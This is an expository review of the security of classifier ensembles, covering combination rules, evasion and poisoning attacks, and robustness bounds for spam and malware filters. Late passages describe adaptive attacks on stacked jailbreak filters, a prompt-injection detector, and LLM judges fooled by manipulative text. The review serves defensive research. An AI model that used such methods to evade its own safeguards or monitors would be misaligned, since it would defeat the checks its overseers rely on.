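# The security of classifier ensembles: combination rules and rejection mechanisms

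## How classifiers are combined and how they are attacked

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a classifier ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers into one decision. Ensembles often make fewer mistakes than a single classifier, and engineers have long used them in spam filtering, network intrusion detection and biometric identification, where some people want the system to fail. An ensemble can be harder to defeat than any of its classifiers, but it can also be easier to defeat than the best of them, and sometimes easier than all of them. Much depends on how the ensemble combines the outputs and on whether one change to an input can fool several classifiers at once.

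### Scores, thresholds and false positives

A spam filter turns each email into a list of numbers, its features, which may be as simple as a 1 or a 0 for whether each of several hundred words appears. It uses the features to compute a score that rises with the evidence for spam, and it blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold.

Such a filter can err by letting spam through or by blocking a legitimate message, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and the detection rate is the share of spam that it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Even at a false positive rate of 1 percent, a filter blocks 100 of every 10,000 legitimate emails, which is more than many offices would accept. Designers therefore usually fix a tolerable false positive rate and then measure the detection rate at that setting. Malware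 detectors work the same way, with files in place of emails.

### Ways to combine classifiers

The classifiers inside an ensemble are its members, and the function that turns their outputs into one decision is the combination rule. Suppose three members, each with a threshold of 0.5, give the same email scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. What happens to the email depends on the rule:

- Under a majority vote the ensemble follows most of its members, so the email passes by two votes to one.
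- Averaging the scores gives 0.53, and the ensemble blocks the email.
- Taking the maximum gives 0.9, and the ensemble blocks it. This is one form of the any-flag rule, under which a single suspicious member is enough. The all-flag rule requires every member to flag the input, and here it would let the email through.
- A learned combiner is a further classifier that takes the three scores as its features and works out from labelled examples how to weigh them.
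- With random choice the ensemble picks one member afresh for each input, and blocks this email one time in three.
- A cascade runs its members in sequence, usually the cheapest first, and hands an input on only when the earlier member is not confident.

Some ensembles can also reject an input instead of classifying it, and send it to a fallback such as blocking or human review.

### Evasion and poisoning

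Evasion means altering an input at test time so that the classifier misclassifies it. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the systematic study of evasion to work on spam filters in 2004. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Against a linear filter, which adds up one weight per word, spammers do best to change the words with the largest weights first. If "lottery" has a weight of 2, "winner" has a weight of 1.5 and the threshold is 2, a message with both words scores 3.5. Misspelling "lottery" lowers the score to 1.5, so the message gets through.

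In general, the attacker solves an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the score of an input x, and let d(x, x′) be the size of the change from x to an altered version x′. The attacker looks for the x′ with the lowest g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d_max is the largest change allowed. For many classifiers, the attacker can use the gradient of g, the direction in which the score changes fastest, to choose which features to alter. The application adds further limits. For example, malware must still work after the attacker edits it.

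The attack radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on it. The lottery email has an attack radius of 1, measured in changed words, and an input that the classifier already gets wrong has a radius of 0. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the worst change within a stated limit. Experiments can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated size can change a given prediction, so the share of inputs with certified correct predictions gives a lower bound.

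Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. In one early demonstration that Biggio and Roli recount, spam stuffed with ordinary words taught a filter to treat those words as signs of spam, and it then blocked legitimate mail. Formally, the attacker solves a nested optimisation problem, choosing the poison that causes the largest error on clean data after the victim trains its classifier as well as it can on the poisoned set. Each trial point may require retraining, so poisoning takes much more computation than evasion. Other poisoning attacks target a few chosen inputs, or plant a hidden pattern that triggers an error whenever the attacker adds it to an input.

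### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the classifier's learned parameters. An attacker with full knowledge knows all four. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do gives the worst case, and a designer who tests under this assumption does not have to rely on any component staying secret.

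An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, label it by querying the target where possible, and train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target. The attacker then develops the attack on the surrogate and tries it on the real system. Attacks made for one classifier often succeed against another, which is called transfer. Biggio and Roli are also sceptical of the idea of an attacker with no knowledge at all. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and must have some idea of which features it uses, since otherwise no edit would affect the score.

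Transferable attacks weaken one of the older arguments for ensembles, that they are difficult to reverse-engineer. One survey lists ensembles for this reason among the defences that work by hiding information. It also describes how attackers used a surrogate model with visible gradients to get around defences that hid their own. An ensemble that is merely hard to inspect may fail in the same way.

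Full knowledge of an ensemble must include its combination rule and any rejection step. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the whole defended system, including those parts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, treats adaptive attacks as a case of full knowledge in which the evaluator explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. It also describes the field's history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

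Ordinary accuracy tests do not show how well a classifier withstands attack. They measure errors on a held-out part of the collected data, and *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) points out that this assumes future inputs will resemble past ones. Attackers deliberately send inputs that do not. The paper proposes simulating attacks before deployment, using an explicit model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

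### Do ensembles help?

For a long time, the belief that combining classifiers makes evasion harder rested mostly on intuition. In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) wrote that nobody had yet investigated how well ensembles hinder evasion, although security systems already relied on them. They studied the question with analytical models and a case study on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter.

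Eight years later, Biggio and Roli wrote in their survey that ensembles can improve security against evasion, for example through rejection or through combination rules designed with attacks in mind, and that they have also been used against poisoning. They added that ensembles "may however worsen security if the base classifiers are not properly combined".

It cites two papers for that warning. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) presents a phishing detector whose ordinary learned combiner lost much of its detection rate when the attacker rewrote the page's code, while the maximum rule lost far less. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) combines a conventional two-class classifier with one-class classifiers, which learn from one class only and score how unlike that class an input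 is. The second paper's main result is a gain in security, so it supports the warning only indirectly, by showing how carefully the combiner was designed.

Two papers are little support for a general rule, though the warning is plausible. A bigger problem is that the survey does not say what baseline "worsen" is measured against. Even the phishing detector's weak combiner did slightly better under attack than the member the attacker was targeting.

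### Three baselines

Suppose three malware detectors, all set to the same false positive rate, each face an attack aimed at them, and still catch 20, 30 and 70 percent of the malicious files. An ensemble of the three, facing an attack aimed at the ensemble, catches 55 percent. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

The ensemble clearly improves on its average member, which catches 40 percent. That average is a fair baseline for a designer who would otherwise have picked a detector at random. It is also the easiest baseline to beat, since one strong member can raise the ensemble well above the average even when the ensemble catches much less than that member would alone.

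The ensemble is 15 percentage points less robust than its strongest member at the same false positive rate, and this loss is its security cost. The strongest member is the one that performs best under attack, which may not be the one with the best ordinary accuracy. The ranking can also change with the strength of the attack, so Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against increasing attack strength. A security cost therefore applies only to a stated attack limit, and a designer can measure it only by attacking the ensemble and each of its members separately.

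The remaining baseline is a single model that uses as much computing as the whole ensemble. Running three detectors takes roughly three times as much computing as running one of the same size, and the same resources might have supported a larger network or more training against simulated attacks. An ensemble may therefore outperform its best member and still be a poor use of computing. The amount of computation varies widely between designs. In DeltaPhish, the member that compares page images needs more than 1.2 seconds per page, while the one that analyzes the code is practically instantaneous. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, can take a thousand predictions for each decision.

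### Why the false positive rate must match

Combination rules change the false positive rate, often by a lot. If three members each flag 1 percent of legitimate emails, and their mistakes are independent, the any-flag rule blocks 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent, of those emails. Real members tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would usually lie between 1 and 3 percent. The all-flag rule lowers the rate to one legitimate email in a million, again assuming independence.

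An any-flag ensemble with a 3 percent false positive rate will catch more spam than a member at 1 percent, but the member could also catch more with a lower threshold. To bring the ensemble back to 1 percent, the designer has to raise the thresholds until each member flags about 0.33 percent of legitimate mail, which makes every member miss more spam. The gain from combining is only the extra spam the ensemble still catches after this adjustment. Corona and colleagues compare their members and combination rules under attack this way, holding the false positive rate at 1 percent.

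### Why the attack must target the ensemble

An attack can fail because it is poorly suited to the target, even if the target is easy to evade. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 case in which the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files tried to evade a nonlinear version of it. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025 percent of the malicious samples, and they attributed the low rate to the nonlinearity. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and evasion became straightforward once researchers used the nonlinear classifier's own gradient. Similarly, crafting an attack against one member of an ensemble and then testing it on the whole ensemble measures how well the attack transfers. A designer may learn very little from this test about how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

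"Ensemble everything everywhere", a recent image classifier, feeds one network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with added noise, and treats the network's intermediate layers as members of the ensemble. Its combination rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest rescaled score for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the classifier and attacked it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent without an attack and 61.8 percent under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks.

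The combination rule and the noise together made the gradient nearly useless to the package. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed their attack on that version, and transferred the result to the real system. Together with a longer search, this cut robust accuracy to 32.6 percent. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise, and then refining the search, cut it to 11.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, robust accuracy fell from 47.9 to 13.8 percent. The tests used only 100 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain drops this large. The results also show that an adaptive attack need not run through every component of the defence. The attackers did better by leaving the combination rule out of their search because they knew how it affected the gradient.

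Attacks need checking as well. An earlier version of the same evaluation put the robustness near zero because a bug let the changes exceed the permitted limit, by a factor of ten according to the evaluators and up to twenty according to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The note argues that the defence keeps some real robustness, and that with a strong model many of the successful changes also alter what a person sees in the picture. Zhang and colleagues accept the correction and find such alterations in some of their examples but not in others. If the note is right, part of the measured failure arises because the limit allows real changes to the picture's content.

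Researchers now apply the same standard to language models, where developers stack several filters to stop jailbreaks, prompts that draw out answers a model should refuse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats such a stack as an ensemble and attacks each member with a search that targets the quantity the member computes. When first proposed, most of these members were tested only against the attacks then available. The paper notes one exception to its approach, a defence for which an adaptive attack exceeded the study's budget.

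## What an attacker must do under each fixed combination rule

Suppose all three members of an ensemble flag a malicious email, and their attack radii on it are 1, 2 and 4 changed words. Under the all-flag rule, the attacker has to evade only one member, so the ensemble's attack radius is exactly 1. Under a majority vote, the attacker has to evade two members. Changing one word can evade only the first, so the radius is at least 2. Under the any-flag rule, the attacker has to evade all three members, and evading the third takes at least four changed words, so the radius is at least 4.

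The argument works for any rule that counts flags. If an ensemble of n members blocks an input when at least k of them flag it, an attacker must fool at least n − k + 1 members to get a malicious input through. The ensemble's radius is therefore at least the (n − k + 1)th smallest of its members' radii. It is smallest under the all-flag rule (k = n) and largest under the any-flag rule (k = 1). A member that already misses the email has a radius of 0, which reduces an all-flag ensemble's radius to 0 but does no harm under the any-flag rule as long as another member flags the email.

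Some attackers want to cause the opposite error, such as making a filter block a competitor's newsletter. They have to make k members flag the input, so under the any-flag rule one false alarm is enough. Lowering k to make evasion harder therefore makes this attack easier.

For weighted votes, the method in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) sorts the members' certified radii in decreasing order and adds up their weights until the sum passes half of the total. The radius of the last member added is a certified radius for the whole vote. In the email example, equal weights give 2, as before. If the weakest member has a weight of 3 and the others have 1 each, the two stronger members hold only two fifths of the vote, and the certified radius falls to 1.

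### One change must fool several members

The figures for the majority vote and the any-flag rule are lower bounds, because the same altered email must fool several members at once. Changing four words may fool the strongest member while the other two still flag the email.

How far the true radius exceeds the bound depends on which words each member relies on. If each relies on a separate set, the attacker must change 1 + 2 = 3 words to win the vote and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 to get past the any-flag rule. If the four words that fool the strongest member include the ones the other two rely on, changing those four is enough to get past the any-flag rule.

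The benefit of separate features also depends on how the attack is limited. In many image attacks, the limit applies to the change in each colour value, and the attacker can alter every pixel. Separate features give no extra protection under this kind of limit, because the attacker can change all three sets of features at once and the size of the attack is still that of the largest change, 4.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) state the bound for votes for a detector of commands that attackers hide in web pages or emails for a language model to read. The detector, AEGIS, applies a linear test to the model's internal state at several layers and flags the text if enough layers vote to flag it. They calculate how large a change to the internal state would cause a false alarm on a harmless text. If the detector needs k votes, the answer is the k-th smallest of the layers'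 radii.

Chen and colleagues present this as an exact value, but it is only a lower bound. If two linear tests are each at distance 1 from their thresholds and respond to perpendicular directions, the smallest change that triggers both has length √2, or about 1.41. If the tests respond to opposite directions, no change triggers both. Chen and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that one change has to satisfy several geometric constraints. Their guarantee that changes below this bound are harmless still holds, but it applies to the model's internal state. An attacker edits text, so the guarantee does not show how many words can be changed harmlessly.

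### A majority vote can be weaker than every member

The bounds apply to one input at a time, and a vote that does well by this measure can still do badly over a set of inputs. Suppose there are five malicious inputs, and the attacker can make one change of limited size to each. The best change to input A fools members 1 and 2, the best change to B fools members 2 and 3, and the best change to C fools members 1 and 3. No permitted change to D or E fools any member.

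Each member fails on two of the five inputs, so each has a robust accuracy of 60 percent. The vote fails on A, B and C, so its robust accuracy is 40 percent. On every input, the vote is at least as robust as the member with median robustness on that input, but its overall accuracy is lower than each member's because the fooled members outvote a different member on each of A, B and C.

With these three members, the vote's lowest possible accuracy is 40 percent. The members fail six times in total, and the vote fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input, so it can fail at most three times. By the same reasoning, a majority vote among any odd number of members can fail nearly, but never fully, twice as often as its average member.

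The six failures could also be distributed so that the attacker can fool all three members on A, but only one member on each of B, C and D. The vote then fails only on A, for a robust accuracy of 80 percent. The any-flag rule also scores 80 percent here, compared with 100 percent in the original arrangement, where no change fools all three members. The members' individual scores are the same in both arrangements, so a designer cannot use them to choose a rule.

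The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more accurate as members are added, provided that they err independently and each is right more than half the time. For example, three independent members that are each right 60 percent of the time reach 64.8 percent accuracy by majority vote. Independence is a poor assumption under attack, because the attacker looks for changes that fool several members at once.

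Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, found a large gap between rules in practice. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and certified them against changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. Their unanimity rule accepts an answer only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the image. If rejected inputs are blocked, a malicious input must fool every member, as under the any-flag rule. Unanimity is therefore safe on an image if at least one member is provably robust there, and a majority vote is safe if more than half are.

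In one ensemble of five, each member was trained to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits. One member alone was provably robust on 16.7 percent of the test images. Together the five reached 84.1 percent under unanimity, against 72.7 percent for a single network trained on all digits. Jonas and Evans could certify almost no robustness for majority votes among five members. This is unsurprising, because only one member had learned to resist attacks on any given digit and a majority needs three. The vote may be more robust than they could certify because, as they point out, certifying members one by one can miss much of an ensemble's real robustness if the members have different weak spots.

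Voting can also make attacks less likely to succeed. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used an automated search for manipulative text to attack language models that grade other models' answers. The attack succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against the weakest model and 19.3 percent of the time against a committee of seven models. The strongest single model is a better baseline, and the attack succeeded against it 42.9 percent of the time. A committee of three, at 39.4 percent, was within the margin of error of that model, while committees of five and seven were clearly better.

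Maloyan notes that the jury theorem cannot explain these results, since several of the models were right less than half the time under attack. The proposed explanation is that text tailored to one model only partly transfers to models from other families. If so, the gain could shrink against an attacker who tunes the text using the committee's joint verdict.

### Averaging lets one member outweigh the rest

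Suppose a positive score counts as a flag, and the ensemble blocks an input if its members' average score is above zero. Scores of 1, 1 and −5 average −1, so the input passes, although two of the three members flag it and a majority vote would have blocked it.

An attacker can fairly easily produce a score like −5. In a filter that adds up one weight per word, each extra word typical of legitimate mail lowers the score further, and there may be no limit to how many the attacker can add. The attacker then needs to target only one member. If all members flag the email, their average score is positive, so the attacker must fool at least one of them, but the radii alone guarantee nothing more. For the email with radii 1, 2 and 4, averaging therefore guarantees a radius of 1, the same as the all-flag rule.

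If the ensemble clips every score to the range from −c to c, a single member can move the average of n scores by at most 2c/n. With c = 1, the three scores become 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.33, and the ensemble blocks the input.

A clipped average is still weaker than a majority vote. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and −1 average −0.13, so the input passes even though two of the three members would block it. Clipping also discards useful evidence. With raw scores of −1, −1 and 5, the ensemble blocks the input because one member is very confident. Clipping lowers the 5 to 1, which brings the average down to −0.33, and the input passes.

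Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so averaging them limits each member's influence without any clipping. Maloyan proves that when an input changes, the averaged probabilities move no further than the members' probabilities do on average. If a change moves three members by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the ensemble moves by at most 0.3, which is half as far as the least stable member but three times as far as the most stable one. Maloyan points out that the result does not cover votes. A small movement can also still change the decision if the average was already close to the threshold.

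Jonas and Evans show that if an average withstands every permitted change, the same members would also be safe under unanimity, because the average can favour the right answer over a wrong one only if at least one member does. They also describe certifying the average as less strict than certifying a single member, but this is not true in general. One member may favour the right answer by 1 under every possible attack and still be outweighed by another that favours a wrong answer by 5. In their experiments, however, certifying the average did work slightly better, with 78.1 percent of images certified against 77.3 percent for their best pair of networks.

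### The price of the any-flag rule

The bounds favor the any-flag rule against evasion, but its members need higher thresholds to keep the total false positive rate at 1 percent. With three independent members, each is limited to a rate of about 0.33 percent. A malicious email starts closer to these higher thresholds, so the attack radii may shrink.

The other rules allow lower thresholds. In a majority vote among three independent members, each can flag 5.9 percent of legitimate mail before the ensemble flags 1 percent. Under the all-flag rule, each can flag 21.5 percent.

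A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each member's scores for legitimate mail follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best attack lowers a score by one point per unit of change. A false positive rate of 1 percent then requires a threshold of 2.33. A malicious email with scores of 3.33, 4.33 and 6.33 has radii of 1, 2 and 4 at that threshold. Adjusting the thresholds so that every option has the same total false positive rate of 1 percent gives:

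| Rule | Legitimate mail each member may flag | Members' radii | Ensemble's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 1% | 4 | 4 |
| Any-flag | 0.33% | 0.61, 1.61, 3.61 | at least 3.61 |
| Majority vote | 5.9% | 1.76, 2.76, 4.76 | at least 2.76 |
| All-flag | 21.5% | 2.54, 3.54, 5.54 | 2.54 |

The any-flag rule still has the best guarantee of the three rules, but its lead is much smaller than the original 4 against 1. It also guarantees less than the strongest member alone. If the change that fools the strongest member also fools the others, the ensemble has a security loss of 0.39 on this email. If the members rely on separate features and the changes needed to fool each one add up, the any-flag radius is 5.83, and the ensemble is much more secure.

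The order can reverse when the members are equally strong. If all three have a radius of 2 at the original threshold, the adjusted guarantees are 1.61 for the any-flag rule, 2.76 for the vote and 3.54 for the all-flag rule.

These figures depend heavily on the members' false positives being independent. If the members always flag the same legitimate emails, combining them does not change the false positive rate, so the any-flag rule has no penalty and the other rules lose the lower thresholds that helped them.

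Chen and colleagues also assume independence when they derive an upper limit on the false alarm rate of their vote. If each of n layers flags a share β of harmless texts, and the detector needs k votes, the limit is exp(−2n(k/n − β)²), provided that k/n is greater than β. For five layers that each flag 10 percent, with three votes required, the limit is 8.2 percent, while the exact rate for independent layers is 0.86 percent. The limit is loose for independent layers, but it can also be too optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because layers of one network are unlikely to err independently. The paper gives the measured rate as 2.9 percent in the results table and 0.29 percent in the text, and only the higher figure fits the reported accuracy.

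In the digit experiments, requiring unanimity caused ensembles to reject some ordinary images. Jonas and Evans report that two networks rejected 5.0 percent of them, five rejected 8.1 percent and ten rejected 9.7 percent. Going from two networks to five raised the certified share from 74.7 to 84.1 percent. Going from five to ten raised it by only 1.3 points, while the rejection rate rose by 1.6 points.

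### Early studies of evasion-hard ensembles

Snort, an open-source network intrusion detector, applies the any-flag rule to a large set of tests. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of all the tests an email triggers and, by default, blocks the email if the total reaches 5. This is equivalent to averaging the scores over all tests and rescaling the threshold. In both systems, developers add new tests as new attacks appear.

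Biggio and colleagues (2009) examined whether adding detectors with new features raises the attacker's effort. They modelled a spammer who gains a fixed amount from each delivered email and loses one unit for every point by which an alteration changes the test scores. The smallest loss that gets an email past the filter is therefore the difference between its total score and the threshold. If an email scores 8 against a threshold of 5, the spammer loses 3 by evading the filter, which is worthwhile if delivery gains 5. If new tests raise the score to 11, the loss rises to 6, and the spammer gives up.

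To try this out, they divided 619 SpamAssassin tests into six groups and added one group at a time. They trained the filter's text classifier on 10,000 emails from a public collection and evaluated the filter on another 65,419. As the number of tests grew, the spammer gained less and less from evasion. New tests also caught most of the spam that had slipped past the previous version. With the larger sets of tests, a spammer who kept using the old evasion method did worse than one who never tried to evade, because the alterations still reduced the spammer's gain but no longer got spam past the filter.

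The model measures how hard evasion is by how much the attacker must change the score, so any test that gives spam a higher score makes evasion harder by definition. The experiment confirms that the added tests raised the scores of real spam, but it does not measure how hard it would be for a spammer to rewrite the emails. The threshold also stayed the same as tests were added, so the false positive rate may have changed. However, the study's measure of success counted each blocked legitimate email as ten times worse than a missed spam, and by that measure the filter improved at every step but one.

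Their other experiment compared a single linear classifier that used all the features with an ensemble that divided the same features at random among several linear classifiers. The ensemble also included SpamAssassin's own text classifier and combined the decisions with the any-flag rule. To evade the ensemble, an attacker has to lower the score of every member that flags the email. No two linear members share a feature, so the numbers of changes needed to evade each of them add up.

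When the attacker could alter one feature, the single classifier missed about 70 percent of spam, while ensembles of three and eleven members missed 35 to 45 percent. The study also found that an attacker had to alter up to twice as many features, on average, against the ensembles as against the single classifier.

However, the ensembles produced slightly more false positives than the single classifier, and they missed more spam when nobody attacked. On a combined measure that weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as missed spam, the single classifier did two to three times better without an attack. This was so even though Biggio and colleagues tuned the ensemble's linear members with a penalty on false positives ten times as high as the single classifier's, and discarded any division of the features that pushed the ensemble's estimated false positive rate above 1 percent. The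 ensembles' advantage of 25 points or more under attack is still large next to the slight rise in false positives, but part of it may arise because the comparison does not hold the false positive rate equal.

*Multiple classifier systems for adversarial classification tasks* (2009) also proposes a measure of how hard a design is to evade, and uses spam filtering to compare a single classifier with an ensemble. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) objected to judging designs only by how hard they are to evade. The harder a filter is to evade, the more closely a successful attack has to resemble legitimate input. Defenders may then take longer to notice the attack, and they have less information to use when they retrain the filter.

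## Averaging classifiers to spread reliance over many features

Averaging classifiers can make a filter harder to evade even if some members don't outvote others. An average of linear classifiers may rely on more features than a single classifier would, so the attacker has to change more of them.

Suppose an email contains five suspicious words, and a linear filter flags it if their weights add up to 5 or more. With weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the email scores 10. An attacker who removes the two heaviest words lowers the score to 3, and the email gets through. If every word has a weight of 2, the email still scores 10, but removing two words leaves 6, so the attacker must remove a third word.

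Even weights can also make a filter less accurate. A spam email with only the first two words scores 7 under the uneven weights, and the filter blocks it. Under the even weights it scores 4 and passes unaltered.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) show in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that if every feature lies between 0 and 1, changing K features lowers a linear score by at most K times the largest absolute weight. The email in the example has to lose more than 5 points, so the attacker needs at least two changes if the largest weight is 4, and at least three if it is 2.

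As with members that rely on separate features, the benefit disappears if the attacker can shift every feature a little. Lowering each of the five features by 0.3 takes 3 points off the score in both cases, because both sets of weights add up to 10. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* likewise finds that the best way to restrict a linear classifier's weights depends on the kind of attack.

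### How averaging evens out the weights

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis warned against giving any single feature too much weight. They thought spreading the weights was too generic a remedy, and designed a classifier specifically to withstand feature deletion.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed several ways to even out the weights. One is an ensemble that averages the scores of several linear classifiers, each trained on the same emails but with a different random part of the features hidden. This is very close to the older random subspace method.

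For example, "lottery" and "winner" might often appear together in spam, with "lottery" the better clue. A member that uses both words might give them weights of 4 and 1. A member that uses only one of them might give that word a weight of 5, even if the word is "winner", because it has no better clue. If one member uses both words, one uses only "lottery" and one uses only "winner", the average weights are 3 for "lottery" and 2 for "winner", counting an unused word as 0. These weights are more even than 4 and 1.

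Bagging instead trains each member on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Every member uses every feature, but a word that stands out in the full training set may stand out less in some of the samples. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, give this as an intuitive reason to expect more even feature weights, and they test the effect experimentally because it is hard to derive mathematically. Designers also use bagging to defend against poisoning, and random feature subsets can help a system decide which inputs to reject.

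The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, and its weight for each feature is the average of the members' weights. It therefore runs as fast as a single member. An attacker still has only one set of weights to defeat, so any gain in security has to come from the values of those weights.

To measure evenness, Kolcz and Teo sort the absolute weights from largest to smallest and calculate F(k), the share of the total held by the k largest. Biggio and colleagues turn this into a single number for n features:

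E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

For weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which add up to 3.8, so E is 0.6. E is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when one feature has all the weight.

### Tests on spam filters

Biggio and colleagues tested both methods on a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007. They trained linear classifiers in two common ways, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM). The features were 20,000 words in one set of experiments and 549 of SpamAssassin's tests in the other. The ensembles had 5, 10 or 20 members.

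The main attack assumed full knowledge of the classifier. Starting with the most heavily weighted feature, it removed signs of spam and added missing signs of legitimate mail until it reached a set number of changes. No other set of that many changes lowers a linear score further, so the attack was equally suited to the averaged ensembles and the single classifiers. However, it altered the feature values directly, and a spammer may not be able to write an email that produces those values.

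Biggio and colleagues measured performance by adding up the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 10 percent, which gives a maximum score of 0.1. Few offices would accept a false positive rate near 10 percent.

On the word features, bagging raised the evenness of logistic regression's weights from 0.309 to as much as 0.346, and of the SVM's from 0.233 to as much as 0.274. It made both classifiers harder to evade at every setting. Random subspaces helped logistic regression slightly, except when the ensemble had only five members. They never made the SVM harder to evade, even when they made its weights a little more even.

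On SpamAssassin's tests, random subspaces raised the SVM's evenness from 0.147 to as much as 0.434 and almost always made the filter harder to evade, while bagging changed little. A likely reason is that nine of the 549 tests, which report the output of SpamAssassin's text classifier, are far better clues than the rest. Under bagging, every member of the ensemble can rely on all nine, but a member that sees a random 30 percent of the tests gets about three of the nine on average and has to use other tests too.

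In the paper's tables for SpamAssassin, every random-subspace ensemble scored slightly below the matching single classifier when there was no attack. The SVM ensemble with the most even weights scored 0.0968, against 0.0983 for the single SVM. The paper's summary nevertheless reports that random subspaces improved accuracy on SpamAssassin as well.

SpamAssassin's developers adjust its default weights by hand to make the filter more robust. These weights had an evenness of 0.601, higher than that of any weights the algorithms learned. The filter with these weights was also much harder to evade than the single classifiers and the bagged ensembles, though some random-subspace ensembles matched it against strong attacks.

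Biggio and colleagues also simulated attackers with incomplete knowledge of which features mattered, by swapping random pairs in the feature ranking or shuffling it completely. An attacker with full knowledge had to change fewer than 20 words to bring the single logistic regression filter down to a score of 0.08. An attacker with the partly scrambled ranking had to change more than 60, and one with the random ranking more than 400. Averaging still helped in some of these tests, but on SpamAssassin the only significant gain came from random subspaces with the SVM.

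### Limiting the weights directly

A designer can also train a single classifier under a fixed limit on the size of every weight. Demontis and colleagues used Drebin, an Android malware detector, to compare this approach with averaging. Their data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, each described by 10,000 features. The ensemble averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on 80 percent of the training apps and half of the features.

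Without an attack, the ensemble was the best detector, catching more than 96 percent of the malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Its largest weight was about 1, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary SVM and 0.5 for an SVM with limited weights. An attacker with full knowledge could reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60 percent by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to do the same to the weight-limited SVM. The weight-limited SVM was also more robust than the ensemble against both this attacker and one who had to train a surrogate. A designer who mainly wants even weights may therefore do better with a single weight-limited model than with an ensemble of 50 models.

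Averaging did not even out every large weight on Drebin. The ordinary SVM's weakest point was a call that reads text messages, and Demontis and colleagues calculated an 89.6 percent chance that an attack would alter this feature. Averaging cut that chance to 4 percent, but the chance for a permission to use account credentials stayed at about two thirds.

### Averages may be easier to imitate

Averaging may help an attacker who must rely on a surrogate, by making the surrogate match the target more closely. An average tends to change less from one training sample to the next than a single classifier, which can change a good deal. Two averages trained on different data may therefore resemble each other more than two single classifiers would.

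Later experiments tested this idea with ensembles of 100 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. The spam filters used 200 word features and 1,377 training emails. Evading the ensembles took more word changes on average than evading single SVMs when the attacker had more than 30 percent of those emails, and fewer when the attacker had less. It also took fewer when the attacker trained on a separate set of emails, regardless of how many. On malicious PDF files the differences were small. Majority voting gave much the same results as averaging.

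The experimenters also introduced gradient correlation, a measure of how well the surrogate identifies the features that matter to the target. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. For each k, they added up the target's absolute weights on the k features that the surrogate ranks highest, and divided by the sum of the target's k largest absolute weights. They then averaged these ratios. If the target's weights are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the surrogate ranks the third feature first and keeps the others in order, the ratios are 1/4, 5/7, 1, 1 and 1, and the gradient correlation is 0.79.

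The ensembles had higher gradient correlations than the single SVMs, but this may be partly because their weights were more even. If all the target's weights are equal, every ratio is 1, even for a surrogate that ranks the features at random. A high value means the attacker loses little by using the surrogate's ranking, but the target may still be hard to evade. The number of words the attacker had to change is better evidence, though it comes from small data sets.

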